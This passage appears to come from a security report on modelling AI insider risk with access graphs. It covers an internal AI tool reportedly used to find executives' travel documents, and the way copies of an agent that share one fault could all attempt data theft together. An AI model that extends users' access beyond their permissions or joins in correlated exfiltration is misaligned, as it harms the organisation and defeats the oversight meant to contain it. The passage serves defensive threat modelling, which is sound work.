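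An agent can also extend its user's access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access might reveal restricted information to employees who have no permission to see it. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes an example from October 2026, when US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel and meetings. To represent this kind of access, the graph needs an arrow from the ability to query a tool to whatever the tool can read. A program that builds the graph only from firewall rules and employees' accounts would miss that arrow.

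Copies of an agent should not count as independent insiders, because they can share a fault. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies and each has a 0.001 chance of attempting a theft, a figure chosen for illustration. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 0.63. If a single fault in the model made all the copies try or none, the chance would be 0.001, but an attempt would involve all 1,000 at once. The analyst can represent such a fault with one hidden parent shared by all the copies, and should keep the limit on outgoing data outside the control of any of them.
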